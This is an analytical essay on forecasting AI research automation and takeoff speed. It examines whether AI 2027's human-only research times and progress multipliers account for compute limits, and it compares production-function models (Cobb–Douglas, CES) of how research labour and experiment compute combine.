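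One of Forethought's interviewees took nearly the opposite view, that many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that picked mainly those could gain a great deal.

Differences in talent between human researchers are weak evidence of how much can be learned from a given amount of compute. Suppose one in ten of a researcher's experiments leads to an advance. If she could predict which ones would succeed and ran only those, she would be ten times as productive. Any further gain would have to come from bigger advances or from experiments that use less compute. An AI much smarter than any human might well achieve both, but we can't infer its multiplier from the differences between human researchers.

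The required gains are also very large. With a multiplier of 2,000, a company makes a year's worth of human progress in about 4.4 hours. In that time its chips do only 4.4 hours of calculations, and it can't start and finish any experiment that takes longer. The AI has to learn as much from those hours of computing as human researchers would from a year of it.

### The argument over Amdahl's law

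In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman objects that AI 2027's multipliers leave no room for a slow step. AI research includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. At a multiplier of 2,000, even a task that takes one hour of a 2,000-hour working year would become a bottleneck if nobody could speed it up.

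Newman rejected Kokotajlo and Lifland's answer that better-chosen experiments can make up for slow ones. In his view, their answer treats progress as the product of two things, the choice of experiments and their execution, when research consists of many activities that can't all make up for one another. He also expected AI to develop good judgment about experiments well after it could write the code for them.

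Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that Newman had argued against large multipliers without saying much about compute. He gave the example of pure mathematics, which he assumed for simplicity needs no compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them 1,000 times faster, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. Like AI research, mathematics consists of many tasks, but the copies could do all of them. An SAR can likewise do every part of a researcher's job, so a sceptic has to argue that experiments, rather than any remaining human task, will hold it back.

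Newman agreed that his objection had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean the work of someone with that job title, but Lifland explained that it should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies do to improve AI's research abilities. This broader definition settled the question of unautomated labour for the SAR and later milestones, but it also made the SAR harder to build, so Newman said he might reconsider the human-only times. His objection still applies to the SC, because an SC leaves the choice of experiments largely to people.

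The exchange didn't settle how far better research can stretch a fixed supply of compute. Greenblatt thought that much better taste and flawless implementation could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He reasoned that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best, and that an AI two such gaps above the best would be 10² = 100 times better. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same extrapolation with smaller starting figures. Squaring their survey's 6.25 for overall ability would give 39, and squaring its 3.25 for taste would give about 10.

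*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for large gains from automation by considering the reverse case, a company with the same total compute as a present-day one but fewer researchers and much less time to think. It concludes that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should expect a company with many more and faster researchers to make far more.

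This is a good reply to the claim that extra labour would be worthless without extra chips, but adding researchers need not speed up progress as much as removing them would slow it. Research methods developed around the current ratio of people to chips, so a company that suddenly lost most of its researchers would do badly partly because it had no methods for working without them. Extra researchers might also help only until they had used up the ways to save compute. Greenblatt himself thought that AI 2027's multipliers were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

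## Do intuitive estimates of human-only research time leave compute limits out?

Kokotajlo and Lifland included the compute limit in the question they asked themselves, but their answers are guesses, so it is harder to tell whether the answers account for it. There is decent evidence that they had the limit in mind, but they published no estimate of how much difference it makes. Their human-only times could easily be too short because they don't fully account for the limit, though nobody can show that they are.

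### What the question fixes

Kokotajlo and Lifland cap the size of a training run and specify in a footnote that compute for experiments stays at the level the company had when it trained the superhuman coder (SC). Lifland likewise told AXRP that the company gets no more training or experiment compute and has to use its existing chips better. A forecaster who answers the question as written therefore has to allow for both limits.

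Kokotajlo and Lifland visibly allow for the training limit in the case where the missing research skills take more compute to teach, for which they guess about 5 years. On Forethought's figures, software supplies half of a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2 a year. Five years at that rate gives

(√10)⁵ ≈ 316,

so the guess is about right if training a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes some 300 times as much compute as training an SC, and if software progress keeps its recent pace on frozen chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how much more compute they had in mind, which makes the guess impossible to check.

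They also respond to people who think compute is the main driver of AI progress. They agree that compute matters a great deal, say that their forecasts account for these bottlenecks, and attribute the disagreement to how severe the bottlenecks are. Kokotajlo said much the same in reply to Steve Newman's criticism, and added that he and his co-authors were very uncertain. But Newman's bottlenecks were mostly tasks that AI might fail to automate, so we learn little from the reply about how a fixed supply of chips affected the human-only times.

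Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI models have kept improving at a fixed compute cost. Someone who has watched this has some direct experience of software progress without extra chips. However, this comparison fixes only the cost of a single model, and the companies' budgets for experiments were growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A company not allowed to use more compute than in its last training run would soon run out of larger models to distil.

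A better argument for short human-only times doesn't depend on compute growth. The forecast assumes that an SC arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that most barriers that could block an SAR that year would also have blocked the SC, so an early SC is evidence that few such barriers exist. Lifland made a similar point on AXRP about the whole takeoff, saying that if full automation of coding came soon, the later steps would probably also need less compute and less algorithmic progress. This is a good reason to expect the remaining gap to be small, but it leaves open how researchers would cross the gap if they could no longer add compute.

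### Where the five years might have come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland published very little about how they arrived at their numbers. They don't discuss how long researchers would wait for experiments in any of their cases. They compare the case where the obstacle is scientific only to the decade of game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero.

The comparison is apt because they suspect that an SC might learn too slowly from data, and EfficientZero stood out for learning games from very little play. But compute and the number of AI researchers were both growing fast in those years, and the human-only condition holds both fixed. The forecast doesn't include an estimate of how much of that progress researchers would have made with the chips they had at the start.

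A company in 2027 would have far more chips than anyone had in AlphaGo's day, but if that supply were frozen, its progress would still slow under Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that every further gain takes a proportional increase in cumulative effort. After 10 years' worth of research, one more year at a constant pace adds 10% to the total, and the tenth such year adds only about 5%. A field whose staff and chips keep growing can add the same percentage every year. Someone who projects the pace of the last decade onto a company with frozen resources will therefore overestimate its progress, unless they correct for the difference.

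Explaining how the scenario got its date, Lifland told AXRP that when the project began, Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already good at most things other than long tasks, and that a few more factors of ten in training aimed at long tasks might be enough. This intuition was about the years before the SC, when companies could buy more chips and get part of the increase by moving compute from other kinds of training. There is no record of whether Kokotajlo thought the same way about the next gap, though it would be natural to do so.

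Research without AI assistants is also much easier to imagine than the other half of the condition, research without additional chips. Everyone in the field remembers working without AI assistants, because that was normal until recently, but no one has seen a leading AI company operate for five years without adding chips.

For the later gaps, the two forecasters replaced intuition with a formula for diminishing returns. They describe it as a model of human labour on a fixed hardware supply, but cumulative labour is the only thing in it, and the 10 years of research it starts from are years in which the hardware grew. If the first guess leaves out the compute limit, the formula has no way of putting it back. Other forecasters have handled this differently. AI Futures Project describes two earlier models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, in which experiment compute is an explicit input to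 research. (The authors of AI 2027 later said that their timelines model, which is separate from the takeoff model, had only labour as an input to software progress.)

No forecaster seems to have said publicly whether holding chips fixed affected their estimate. Lifland came closest when he admitted that the human-only times are the weakest part of the method, but he didn't say whether they are too long or too short.

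### Planners usually underestimate

Newman also doubted the human-only times for a more general reason. People tend to underestimate how long complicated projects take, even when they try to allow for this, and he saw no reason why a forecast of superintelligence should be an exception. He collected the replies in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*.

Kokotajlo thought the criticism was reasonable to the extent that the forecast resembled planning. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that it applies to estimates of human-only time but not to progress multipliers. A multiplier compares two teams doing the same research, so unforeseen trouble that doubles the work for both leaves the ratio unchanged. Underestimating the human-only time, however, makes the forecast date too early. Greenblatt added that the human-only times were already quite long.

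Lifland gave the objection little weight because of his own forecasting record. Over the previous three years, he had moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from about 2060 to about 2031. If he had added time for unexpected difficulties, his original date would have been even further from his later one. Newman accepted that this counted against his position, but suggested, without claiming to have evidence, that recent progress had also revealed how much more was left to do.

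Lifland's record is good evidence about AI progress in general but weak evidence about progress with a fixed supply of chips, because companies were adding compute throughout the period in which he was too pessimistic. He could still overestimate what researchers would achieve without more chips.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises a related objection to the timelines forecast, that people are bad at listing the abilities a task requires, so new gaps turn up once AI has closed the listed ones. A reply says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first takeoff gap in a similar way, by listing what an SC might lack. Under their rules, a missing item could take especially long to address, because the researchers could not use a larger training run.

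### If five years should have been ten

Suppose that the guess of 5 years from median researcher to SAR really describes researchers whose compute keeps growing, and that half of past progress came from compute. With compute frozen, the researchers would progress at half the pace and need

5 / 0.5 = 10 years.

This matches the longer case that Kokotajlo and Lifland worked through themselves, in which the next gap, from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), takes 60 human-only years instead of 19. With a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250, this becomes

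60 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10) ≈ 0.94

calendar years instead of 0.3. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of the assumed progress that came from growing compute | Human-only years, median researcher to SAR | Human-only years, SAR to SIAR | Calendar years, SAR to SIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 19 | 0.30 |
| A quarter | 6.7 | 30 | 0.46 |
| Half | 10 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Three quarters | 20 | 240 | 3.8 |

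This is an illustration, not a corrected forecast. If Kokotajlo and Lifland fully allowed for frozen chips, the first row is the right one. For the third row, if the first gap is also doubled and the change is carried through to artificial superintelligence (ASI), getting from SC to ASI takes about 2.7 years instead of 0.8, using the median inputs and the same multipliers. That is a large change, but the takeoff would still be very fast.

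Freezing the chips could also slow progress by more than a factor of two. Half of past progress may have come directly from larger training runs, but growing compute also let researchers run more experiments, and some of the software progress depended on those. If freezing the chips halved the pace of software progress as well, the researchers would need 20 years. But some of the work needs few extra chips. If the SC lacks only the right training environments, and these take no more compute than the old ones, most of the work is designing, building and testing them.

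AI 2027 already allows for such figures, since its lognormal distribution for this first step implies about a 29% chance that the step takes more than 10 years. If the estimate leaves out compute limits, correcting it would make long times the central case instead of one of the less likely outcomes.

The calculation also works in reverse, from an estimate of the returns to research effort, r, to a number of years. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an argument by Erdil and Barnett that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for how much research relies on data and experiment compute. They agree that these need accounting for, but reply that their own estimate of r is higher. That reply is weak because their estimate, 4, comes from the same guess of 5 years. If r were 1, a fivefold rise in the multiplier would take a fivefold rise in total effort, from 10 years of research to 50, so the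 step would take 40 years. Davidson's later estimate of 1.2 would imply about 28 years. The guess of 5 years is therefore far below what some other forecasters' figures imply, but the difference between 5 and 28 years doesn't measure the effect of compute, because much of the disagreement with Davidson is about how to count new capabilities.

### Chips that keep arriving

The takeoff model also leaves out the new chips a real company would keep receiving after it built an SC, and this omission makes the forecast too slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland list it among the model's limitations, and they think an intelligence explosion is more likely if hardware grows at least a little.

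The effect is small in their median case. If growing compute adds as much progress each year as human researchers do without AI, a company with a multiplier of 5 makes 6 human-only years of progress per calendar year instead of 5, and one with a multiplier of 25 makes 26 instead of 25. Adding this to the reconstructed formula shortens the gap from SC to SAR from 0.40 years to 0.36, and the gap from SAR to SIAR by only about 2%. New chips would also allow more experiments, so the true effect is probably somewhat larger.

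For research without AI, the two omissions cancel out. If chips will keep arriving anyway, a guess that assumes growing compute is more realistic than one that assumes frozen compute. In the illustration above, the work would take 10 years through software alone, but growing compute doubles the pace, so the researchers finish in 5 years, as they guessed.

With AI help, the guess stops working. If AI makes software progress 25 times as fast and compute grows as before, the work takes

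10 / (25 + 1) ≈ 0.38 years.

A forecaster who divides the 5 years by 25 gets 0.2 years, or about half as long. This wrongly applies the multiplier to all 5 years, including the part of the progress that came from new chips.

### Counting the same shortage twice

A forecaster trying not to leave the limit out can also overcorrect. Suppose again that humans would take 10 years with a frozen chip supply and 5 years with a growing one, and that a company with AI researchers would do the same work in 0.4 years with a frozen supply. The AI researchers are then 25 times as fast as humans with a frozen supply and 12.5 times as fast as humans with a growing one. Both multipliers are correct, but each applies only to the human research time used to calculate it.

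| | Multiplier of 25 (humans with frozen chips) | Multiplier of 12.5 (humans with growing chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (humans with frozen chips) | 0.4 years | 0.8 years, limit counted twice |
| 5 years (humans with growing chips) | 0.2 years, limit left out | 0.4 years |

As written, AI 2027's method belongs in the top left cell. AI 2027 defines the multiplier by comparing teams with and without AI that have the same compute, and according to a footnote, the multiplier takes compute bottlenecks into account. An appendix allows total compute and the size of the largest training run to increase by perhaps 1%, but only for trying out improved algorithms.

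According to the same appendix, though, the team without AI has the compute supply it would have if current growth trends continued, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed hardware supply. Most likely, the trend determines how many chips the company has at the start, and the number barely changes after that. If Kokotajlo and Lifland instead pictured a larger stock of chips at each later milestone, their multipliers are probably a little too high for the frozen stock in the human-only question. They say that AI systems would be better than people at using a lot of compute, so extra chips would raise the multiplier.

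A forecaster can separate the human-only time from the multiplier by asking whether human researchers working alone would face the same chip shortage. If they would, for example because they couldn't do a larger training run, the delay belongs in the human-only time. If the shortage exists only because thousands of AI researchers want to run experiments, the delay belongs in the multiplier, and adding it to the human-only time too would count it twice.

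### Asking the same forecasters twice

Forecasters could check fairly easily whether their estimates leave out compute limits by answering two versions of the question, one in which the company's chips and largest training run stay as they were when it built the SC, and one in which both keep growing at the recent rate. In both versions, the number of researchers stays fixed and nobody may use AI to help.

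Someone who thinks half of past progress came from compute should give an estimate at least twice as long for frozen chips as for growing chips. If they answer 5 years both times, either they think compute hardly matters for this gap or they are overlooking whether chips are frozen or growing. Asking them separately what share of past progress came from compute would show which. General optimism about projects shouldn't affect the comparison much, because it would shorten both estimates by a similar proportion.

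People who see both versions will realise that they are supposed to give different answers. It would therefore help to show some forecasters only the frozen version and others only the growing version before showing anyone both. Suppose the two groups gave similar answers, but the same people then gave 10 and 5 years when they saw both versions. That would suggest that a single question about frozen chips isn't enough to make people think about the chips. It would also be a good reason to doubt AI 2027's human-only times, since nothing in the forecast suggests that they were compared with estimates for growing compute.

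Paired questions were informative in the informal Slack poll behind the multipliers, where a single question wouldn't have revealed that compute seems to matter more as it becomes scarcer. The two authors and the four FutureSearch forecasters would be an obvious first group to ask paired questions about human-only research time. Six people are too few to settle how long the research would take, but comparing each person's two answers would show whether they had accounted for compute limits.

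A second check would be to calculate part of the human-only time instead of guessing it. In early 2024 Lifland wrote a model with a pool of possible experiments, each with a value and an implementation time. A forecaster could give such a model a fixed number of chips and count how many useful experiments the researchers complete each year. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach somewhat promising but didn't find the time to develop it.

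## How can research labour and compute be combined in one equation?

To calculate how much a fixed supply of chips would slow research, a forecaster needs a production function, a rule that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Economists use such functions to relate a country's workers and machines to its income. For AI research, the inputs are usually research labour, L, and compute, C, and the output, Y, is the pace of software progress. For convenience, all three are set to 1 today, so Y = 5 means software improves five times as fast as now.

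### Three production functions

The simplest function counts only labour:

Y = L.

Ten times the labour gives ten times the progress, however few chips there are. The Cobb–Douglas function includes both inputs:

Y = L^(1−a) × C^a.

The exponent *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on compute. One per cent more compute raises output by about *a* per cent, and one per cent more labour raises it by about (1 − *a*) per cent. With *a* = 0.5 and fixed compute, output grows with the square root of labour. Every tenfold increase in labour then makes research about 3.2 times as fast, however much labour has already grown.

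The third function has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

As before, a is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), is roughly the percentage by which a cost-minimising company will increase its ratio of labour to compute if labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute. At ρ = 1 the inputs replace each other perfectly. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and economists call the inputs complements, because more of one is of little use without more of the other.

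The table keeps compute at 1 and sets a to 0.5.

| Research labour | Labour only | Cobb–Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 10.4 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 19.9 | 5.5 |

For example, with a hundred times the labour and ρ = −0.2, L^ρ is 100^(−0.2) = 0.398. The average of 0.398 and 1 is 0.699, and 0.699^(−5) = 6.0. The values in the last three columns are close in the first row and far apart in the last, so it's hard to tell from data on modest changes in labour which function is right for very large ones.

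### The ceiling

The two CES columns level off because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, if ρ is negative. With unlimited labour that term disappears, which leaves

Y = (a × C^ρ)^(1/ρ) = a^(1/ρ) × C.

With a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and today's compute, this is 0.5^(−5) = 32. No amount of labour can make research more than 32 times as fast, although doubling the chips would double the ceiling. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

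| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

A lower ceiling also limits research after a much smaller increase in labour. Reaching half the ceiling takes 17 times today's labour at ρ = −0.4 and about 14,000 times at ρ = −0.2.

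The weight a also matters, although it gets less attention. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute's weight is about two thirds, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Between 59% and 75% of that spending went to compute rather than researchers, depending on what is counted. The estimate assumes competitive markets, in which an input's share of spending matches its contribution to output. With a = 2/3 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 1.5⁵ = 7.6 instead of 32. That is almost as low as the ceiling for ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, so forecasters who agree on ρ could still disagree about whether compute stops an intelligence explosion early.

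### The argument that an explosion would stall

Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research labour and experiments are probably complements. If labour were the only input, they would consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not. They doubt that it is, because AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of any software field they know of, each at three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but concede that it doesn't show whether labour could replace experiments.

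Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to ρ ≈ −0.43 and, with equal weights, to a ceiling of about five times today's pace of progress. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. But the ceiling limits only the speed of progress, so a company at the ceiling could still make its software ten times as efficient if it had enough time. Their conclusion also requires ideas to get harder to find.

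Erdil and Barnett also point out that programmers had already automated much of their work, through software libraries and then AI tools, without dramatically accelerating research. But they wrote this in early 2025, when AI systems still wrote little of the code at a company like Anthropic, so we can't learn much from it about the heavier automation since. They call all this evidence low-quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

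### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this stretches the formula too far. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. Nobody has tested CES over such a range, and economists like it mainly for its convenient mathematics. The estimates also come from businesses that hired more workers, not from ones whose workers became much smarter or faster.

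These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 5, but they apply equally to Cobb–Douglas, which is the same formula with ρ set to 0 and which Forethought had assumed in an earlier report. Without the extrapolation, nobody has shown whether research would stall or keep accelerating.

Davidson also expects companies to reorganise research around abundant labour. A factory that suddenly has too many workers for its machines gains little from them in the first year, but over decades an industry can invent methods that suit the new mix. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why Cobb–Douglas describes long-run growth well. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could rely on smaller experiments, design better ones, or write better software around existing models. Davidson thinks limited compute prevents an explosion only if it holds back all of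 these approaches.

The best answer to this is that the routes can stop producing gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI might improve some algorithms much faster than others and cause only a temporary growth spurt. The spurt ends when the slower-improving algorithms become the bottleneck, or when the faster-improving ones approach a natural limit. For instance, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. New research methods also need testing, and some of those tests will need chips.

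Davidson borrows an extreme example from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour replaces compute completely. A company with unlimited AI workers could, in principle, have them do a neural network's calculations in their heads. Davidson doesn't claim that this is feasible. In practice it wouldn't save chips, because AI workers run on chips themselves and would use far more than an ordinary experiment does.

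His third argument is that the limit would matter only late. After considering what unlimited labour could do with today's chips, and discussing this with AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He says the predictions within this range barely differ until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

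Davidson's own formula shows an earlier effect. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, so the next milestone takes about three times as long at ρ = −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, the difference is sixteenfold. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can also accept a low ceiling. His case against low ceilings relies on the same kinds of lists and interviews as AI 2027's multipliers, and for those multipliers the lists gave much larger speed-ups than the researchers' direct estimates.

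Davidson's view is closer to Epoch AI's than these arguments suggest. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, and says he isn't sure whether he and Epoch AI disagree about the conclusion.

### A company with an abacus

In a reply to Davidson, Greenblatt criticised CES itself, using the example of an AI company with today's staff, whose only computer is a man with an abacus. Someone there could set the company's current labour and compute to 1, assume equal weights and ρ = −0.4, and conclude that modern chips would make research at most 5.7 times as fast. CES treats the inputs symmetrically, so fixed labour limits the gains from more compute, just as fixed compute limits the gains from more labour. The conclusion is absurd, and Greenblatt thinks the same reasoning about today's chips deserves no more trust.

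Davidson answered that equal weights would be wrong for the imaginary abacus company, because compute would be so scarce there that another researcher would be worth almost nothing. Real companies pay a great deal for both talented researchers and chips, which suggests that neither input is a hard bottleneck now. Greenblatt's historical version of the argument is harder to answer.

In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current boom, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight factors of ten. Research labour grew by three or four. According to CES, the importance of compute relative to labour is

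(a × C^ρ) / ((1 − a) × L^ρ).

If compute has grown 10,000 times as much as labour since 2012 and ρ is −0.4, the importance of compute relative to labour has fallen by a factor of 10,000^0.4 ≈ 40. So if the two are equally important today, compute was 40 times as important as labour in 2012, and hiring more researchers then would have added very little. This value of ρ also implies that companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips became cheaper, which they don't seem to have done.

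Davidson found this convincing as long as C means raw compute, and said it pushed him towards values of ρ above −0.2. However, the formula fits history better if C stands for the number of experiments that are close in size to the largest training run. If such an experiment uses 1% of the compute of that run, a company can afford

100 × total compute / compute of the largest run

of them. When both kinds of compute grow tenfold, this number doesn't change. Davidson guesses that it has fallen slightly over the past decade, while effective labour has grown about tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, experiments would then have become only about 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5 times as important relative to labour, which is believable. This version also explains the spending, since a company has to keep buying chips just to run the same number of large experiments.

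It conflicts with another of Davidson's replies, that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. That is true only of experiments at a fixed level of capability, not of those that have to grow with the frontier. Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, their falling number would have slowed algorithmic progress. But the growth in labour could have hidden the slowdown. With equal weights today and ρ = −0.4, the tenfold increase in labour would have made research about four times as fast even with no additional experiments.

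Greenblatt's best argument against the near-frontier version is a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly. If labour and compute are strong complements, the formula implies that the aliens would gain little from more compute. Davidson thinks they would still benefit, for example by letting a program search through possible network designs, and considers this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. The choice between counting chips and counting large experiments also explains why Whitfill and Wu reach opposite conclusions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

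### When ideas get harder to find

A production function gives the pace of research for the inputs at one moment. Whether progress explodes depends on what each advance does to the pace of the next. To model this, forecasters adapt an equation that Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, with R for research input, it is

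growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β).

A is the efficiency of software and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ / β.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the same substitution. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. With λ = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15% if β = 0.4 and lowers it by 13% if β = 0.8.

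This calculation uses the labour-only function. It holds constant the compute that runs the AI researchers and assumes they need none for experiments. Epoch AI warns that the calculation overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter. Epoch AI's most reliable data, from the chess program Stockfish, give an r of about 0.83. These data measure research effort by the number of tests run on the program, so they don't show what labour would achieve without more tests.

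A forecaster can replace R with one of the other production functions. With Cobb–Douglas and fixed experiment compute, R grows only as A^(1−a), so the condition for acceleration becomes r × (1 − a) > 1. Ho and Whitfill's value of two thirds for a cuts the effective returns to a third of r, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Applying this cut to AI 2027's r of 4 would count scarce chips twice, because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that r from multipliers that already allow for them.

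With CES and a negative ρ, R approaches its ceiling and stops growing, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Ho and Whitfill point out that the explosion then ends however high r is. It can continue only if better software also lets the same compute run more useful experiments. If the number of useful experiments and the number of AI researchers both grow in proportion to A, R doubles whenever A does, and the condition is r > 1 again. If the number of useful experiments grows only as the square root of A, experiments become the scarcer input and r has to be above 2.

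| Research input with fixed chips | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Labour only | r > 1 |
| Cobb–Douglas, a = 1/2 | r > 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas, a = 2/3 | r > 3 |
| CES with negative ρ, number of useful experiments fixed | impossible |
| The same, but useful experiments grow as the square root of A | r > 2 |
| The same, but useful experiments grow in proportion to A | r > 1 |

The exact value of ρ doesn't appear in the table. It affects how fast research gets and how long an explosion lasts before it stalls, but if ρ is negative, whether the acceleration lasts depends on r and on how quickly the compute needed per experiment falls.

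The ceiling can also come from human labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies CES to the many tasks that make up research, of which AI can do only some. If AI can do a share p of the tasks and the elasticity between tasks is σ, people limit the speed-up to

(1 / (1 − p))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. The limit rises as AI becomes more capable, so an explosion is possible even if AI never does every task. Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion in 49% of cases. The paper states that they leave out experiment compute, so this figure doesn't include the bottleneck that Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about.

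Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right function for combining people, AI and experiment compute, because it depends on what greater intelligence adds to research, which is poorly understood. They propose measuring how much research output currently rises when AI improves by a small amount. That would avoid choosing a function, but the result could change once chips became scarcer relative to labour.

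### A pool of experiments

None of these equations includes the time an experiment takes. The Jones equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ord calls the length of one cycle of AI improving AI the generation time. If each generation needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four a year. Each could be a very large improvement, but progress couldn't become infinitely fast, even when r is above 1 and the Jones equation predicts that it would.

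Lifland's 2024 simulation, outlined in unfinished notes called *Pseudocode for the model*, represents these waits directly. It begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency and randomly drawn times for design, programming, running and analysis. Ten research teams, which stand in for the whole company, choose from the pool. A team can start another experiment while earlier ones run, but can have no more than three running at once.

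A number T represents a team's research taste. The team draws T experiments at random and picks the one with the largest gain per unit of working time. On average, the best of ten random draws is better than about 91% of the pool, and the best of a hundred is better than about 99%. The benefit of a higher T depends on whether a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest.

When a team finishes analysing an experiment, the company's algorithms become more efficient by that experiment's gain. The better algorithms produce better AI, which speeds up design, programming and analysis for all the teams. Better AI doesn't shorten an experiment's basic run time, although better monitoring can reduce how much of that time a team has to wait. The company's physical compute also grows during the simulation.

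If an average run takes four weeks, the ten teams can't finish more than

10 × 3 / 4 = 7.5

experiments a week, however quickly AI writes the code. This is a ceiling on the number of experiments and not on progress, because the teams can still choose more valuable ones or monitor them better. CES combines all of these effects in the single number ρ. In the simulation, a forecaster can change each of them separately and compare the assumptions with what researchers know about their own work.

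The simulation is still too crude to forecast with. Lifland set the schedule of AI speed-ups by hand and chose other constants so that a typical run without automation looked reasonable. All ten teams have the same taste. Most importantly for the compute question, the simulation doesn't count the chips each experiment uses. Growing compute makes the AI better but doesn't let the teams run more experiments. The limit stays at three per team, though Lifland's notes say it should probably rise over time. To model a company with a fixed supply of chips, he would have to specify how much compute each experiment uses and make the teams share the total.

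## How does leaving out compute differ from assuming faster capability gains?

Both mistakes lead forecasters to predict advances too early. Leaving out compute makes them overestimate what extra research labour can achieve, while assuming faster capability gains makes them overestimate the pace of progress, whether or not AI helps with the research.

Suppose the pace of software progress, Y, follows the even Cobb–Douglas function √(L × C), where labour L and compute C both equal 1 today. One forecaster leaves out compute and uses Y = L. Another uses the right function but believes that everything improves twice as fast as it does.

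| Situation | True pace | Labour only | Trend doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour, today's chips | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 times the labour, today's chips | 3.2 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 100 times the labour, today's chips | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| No AI labour, half the chips | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |

The labour-only forecast is right while AI adds no labour and the chips stay the same. It gives 3.2 times the true pace with ten times the labour, and 10 times the true pace with a hundred times the labour. The doubled trend gives twice the true pace in every row. With four times the labour, both forecasts give a pace of 4, when the true pace is 2.

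The two errors need different corrections. Halving every number corrects the doubled trend, but doing the same to the labour-only numbers would make the correct first row wrong and still leave the third row five times too fast.

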